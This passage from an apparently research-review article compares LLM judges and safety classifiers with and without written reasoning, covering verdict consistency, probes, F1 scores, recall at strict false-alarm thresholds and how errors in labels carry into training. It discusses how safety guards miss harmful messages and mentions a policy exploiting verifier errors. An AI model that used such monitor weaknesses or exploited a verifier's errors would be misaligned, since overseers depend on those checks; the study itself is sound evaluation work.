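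Explanations can still make safety verdicts more consistent. When Feng and colleagues removed them, 10 of the 13 judges became less consistent on the easy safety questions and 9 did on the hard ones. Qwen3-30B's share of inconsistent pairs on the hard questions rose from 37.9% to 78.5%. Reasoning may help a judge apply its own standard more consistently without bringing that standard closer to the one behind the human labels.

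In another experiment, the same team had a judge write one rubric per question and apply it to every pair of responses to that question. This reduced inconsistency by 16.1% across all question types, so part of the inconsistency comes from judges changing their criteria from one pair to the next.

Probes improve little on the verdicts for data about harm. In Mukherjee and Sitaram's study, the verdicts matched 60.8% of human labels on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of human safety preferences, and the best probe matched 64.7%. On HH-RLHF, labeled by Anthropic's crowdworkers, the verdicts matched 58.2% and the probe only 55.5%. Noise in the crowdworkers' labels limits both figures. If a probe trained on human labels can't predict these choices better than the verdicts do, a rationale written without those labels may not do much better.

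### Safety classifiers and false alarms

Safety classifiers, or guards, allow a closely matched test of reasoning about harm, although they decide whether a single message is harmful rather than produce preference labels. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained copies of a 1.2-billion-parameter Llama model on 127,465 conversations, each with verdicts and a written rationale. One copy learned to write the rationale and then the verdicts, and another learned to give only the verdicts. Their training was otherwise the same.

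The measure was F1, which combines the share of harmful messages that a guard flags with the share of its flags that are correct. Over three training runs, the reasoning guard averaged 81.35 and the direct guard 81.42, a difference well within the variation between runs. An even smaller model of a different type, with 395 million parameters and no reasoning, scored 82.90 and used roughly a hundredth of the computation.

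When Na sampled new rationales for the same input, the majority verdict changed only about 5% of the time. Na takes this as a sign that the model has usually decided before it starts to write. Na acknowledges that the tests may also be too easy for reasoning to make a difference.

Researchers at Apple found that reasoning raised accuracy but made a model miss more harmful messages when false alarms had to be rare (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025, *Reasoning's Razor*). A service that screens millions of harmless messages must keep false alarms rare, so it may set its threshold high enough that it flags only 1% of harmless messages. At that false-alarm rate, a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model caught 40.0% of harmful messages without reasoning and 13.8% with it.

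The cause is the sharpening described in the previous section. At the ordinary threshold of 0.5, the reasoning classifier flagged 76.9% of harmful messages and 15.3% of harmless ones. Many of these false positives had scores close to 1, so a threshold high enough to remove them also removed most of the correct flags. In one example, the probability the model gave that a harmless message was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned.

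Having the model state its confidence didn't solve the problem, and on several datasets this method caught no harmful messages at the 1% threshold. Li and colleagues had found stated probabilities useful for preference labels, but they measured average calibration rather than performance at a strict threshold. Combining the scores from the two modes worked better, and Chegini and colleagues report that it kept both the higher accuracy and the recall at few false alarms.

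The two studies' results differ more on accuracy than on the value of direct scores, perhaps because they used models of different sizes. The studies also aren't fully independent, since both used the same collection of rationales for training and many of the same test sets.

A developer who trains on every preference label doesn't need a threshold, so this loss wouldn't affect the labels directly. It would matter to a developer who discards uncertain labels and keeps, say, only those above 0.95 or below 0.05. If reasoning has pushed the labeler's mistakes to the ends of the scale, those mistakes will pass the filter along with the correct choices.

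### From better verdicts to better policies

A more accurate judge won't necessarily train a better policy, as Google's results with summarizers showed. Zhang and colleagues tested their verifiers by having them pick the best of several finished solutions, so no policy could learn to exploit the verifiers' errors. They left reinforcement learning with these verifiers, and tasks with no single correct answer, to later work.

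Mukherjee and Sitaram also used the preferences their probes recovered as labels for direct preference optimization, and report that these labels worked better for training than the judges' own verdicts. But the improvement came from human labels and the judges' activations, so it is evidence that better labels help in general, not that written reasoning does.

Much of the 10-point gain on RewardBench came from math and code, so it is a poor guide to what reasoning would add for an assistant that mostly gives advice or declines harmful requests. The responses in the assistant's training pairs would also come from a single model and often be close in quality. Feng and colleagues' hard set contains pairs like these, and nearly half of the judges were more consistent on it without an explanation.
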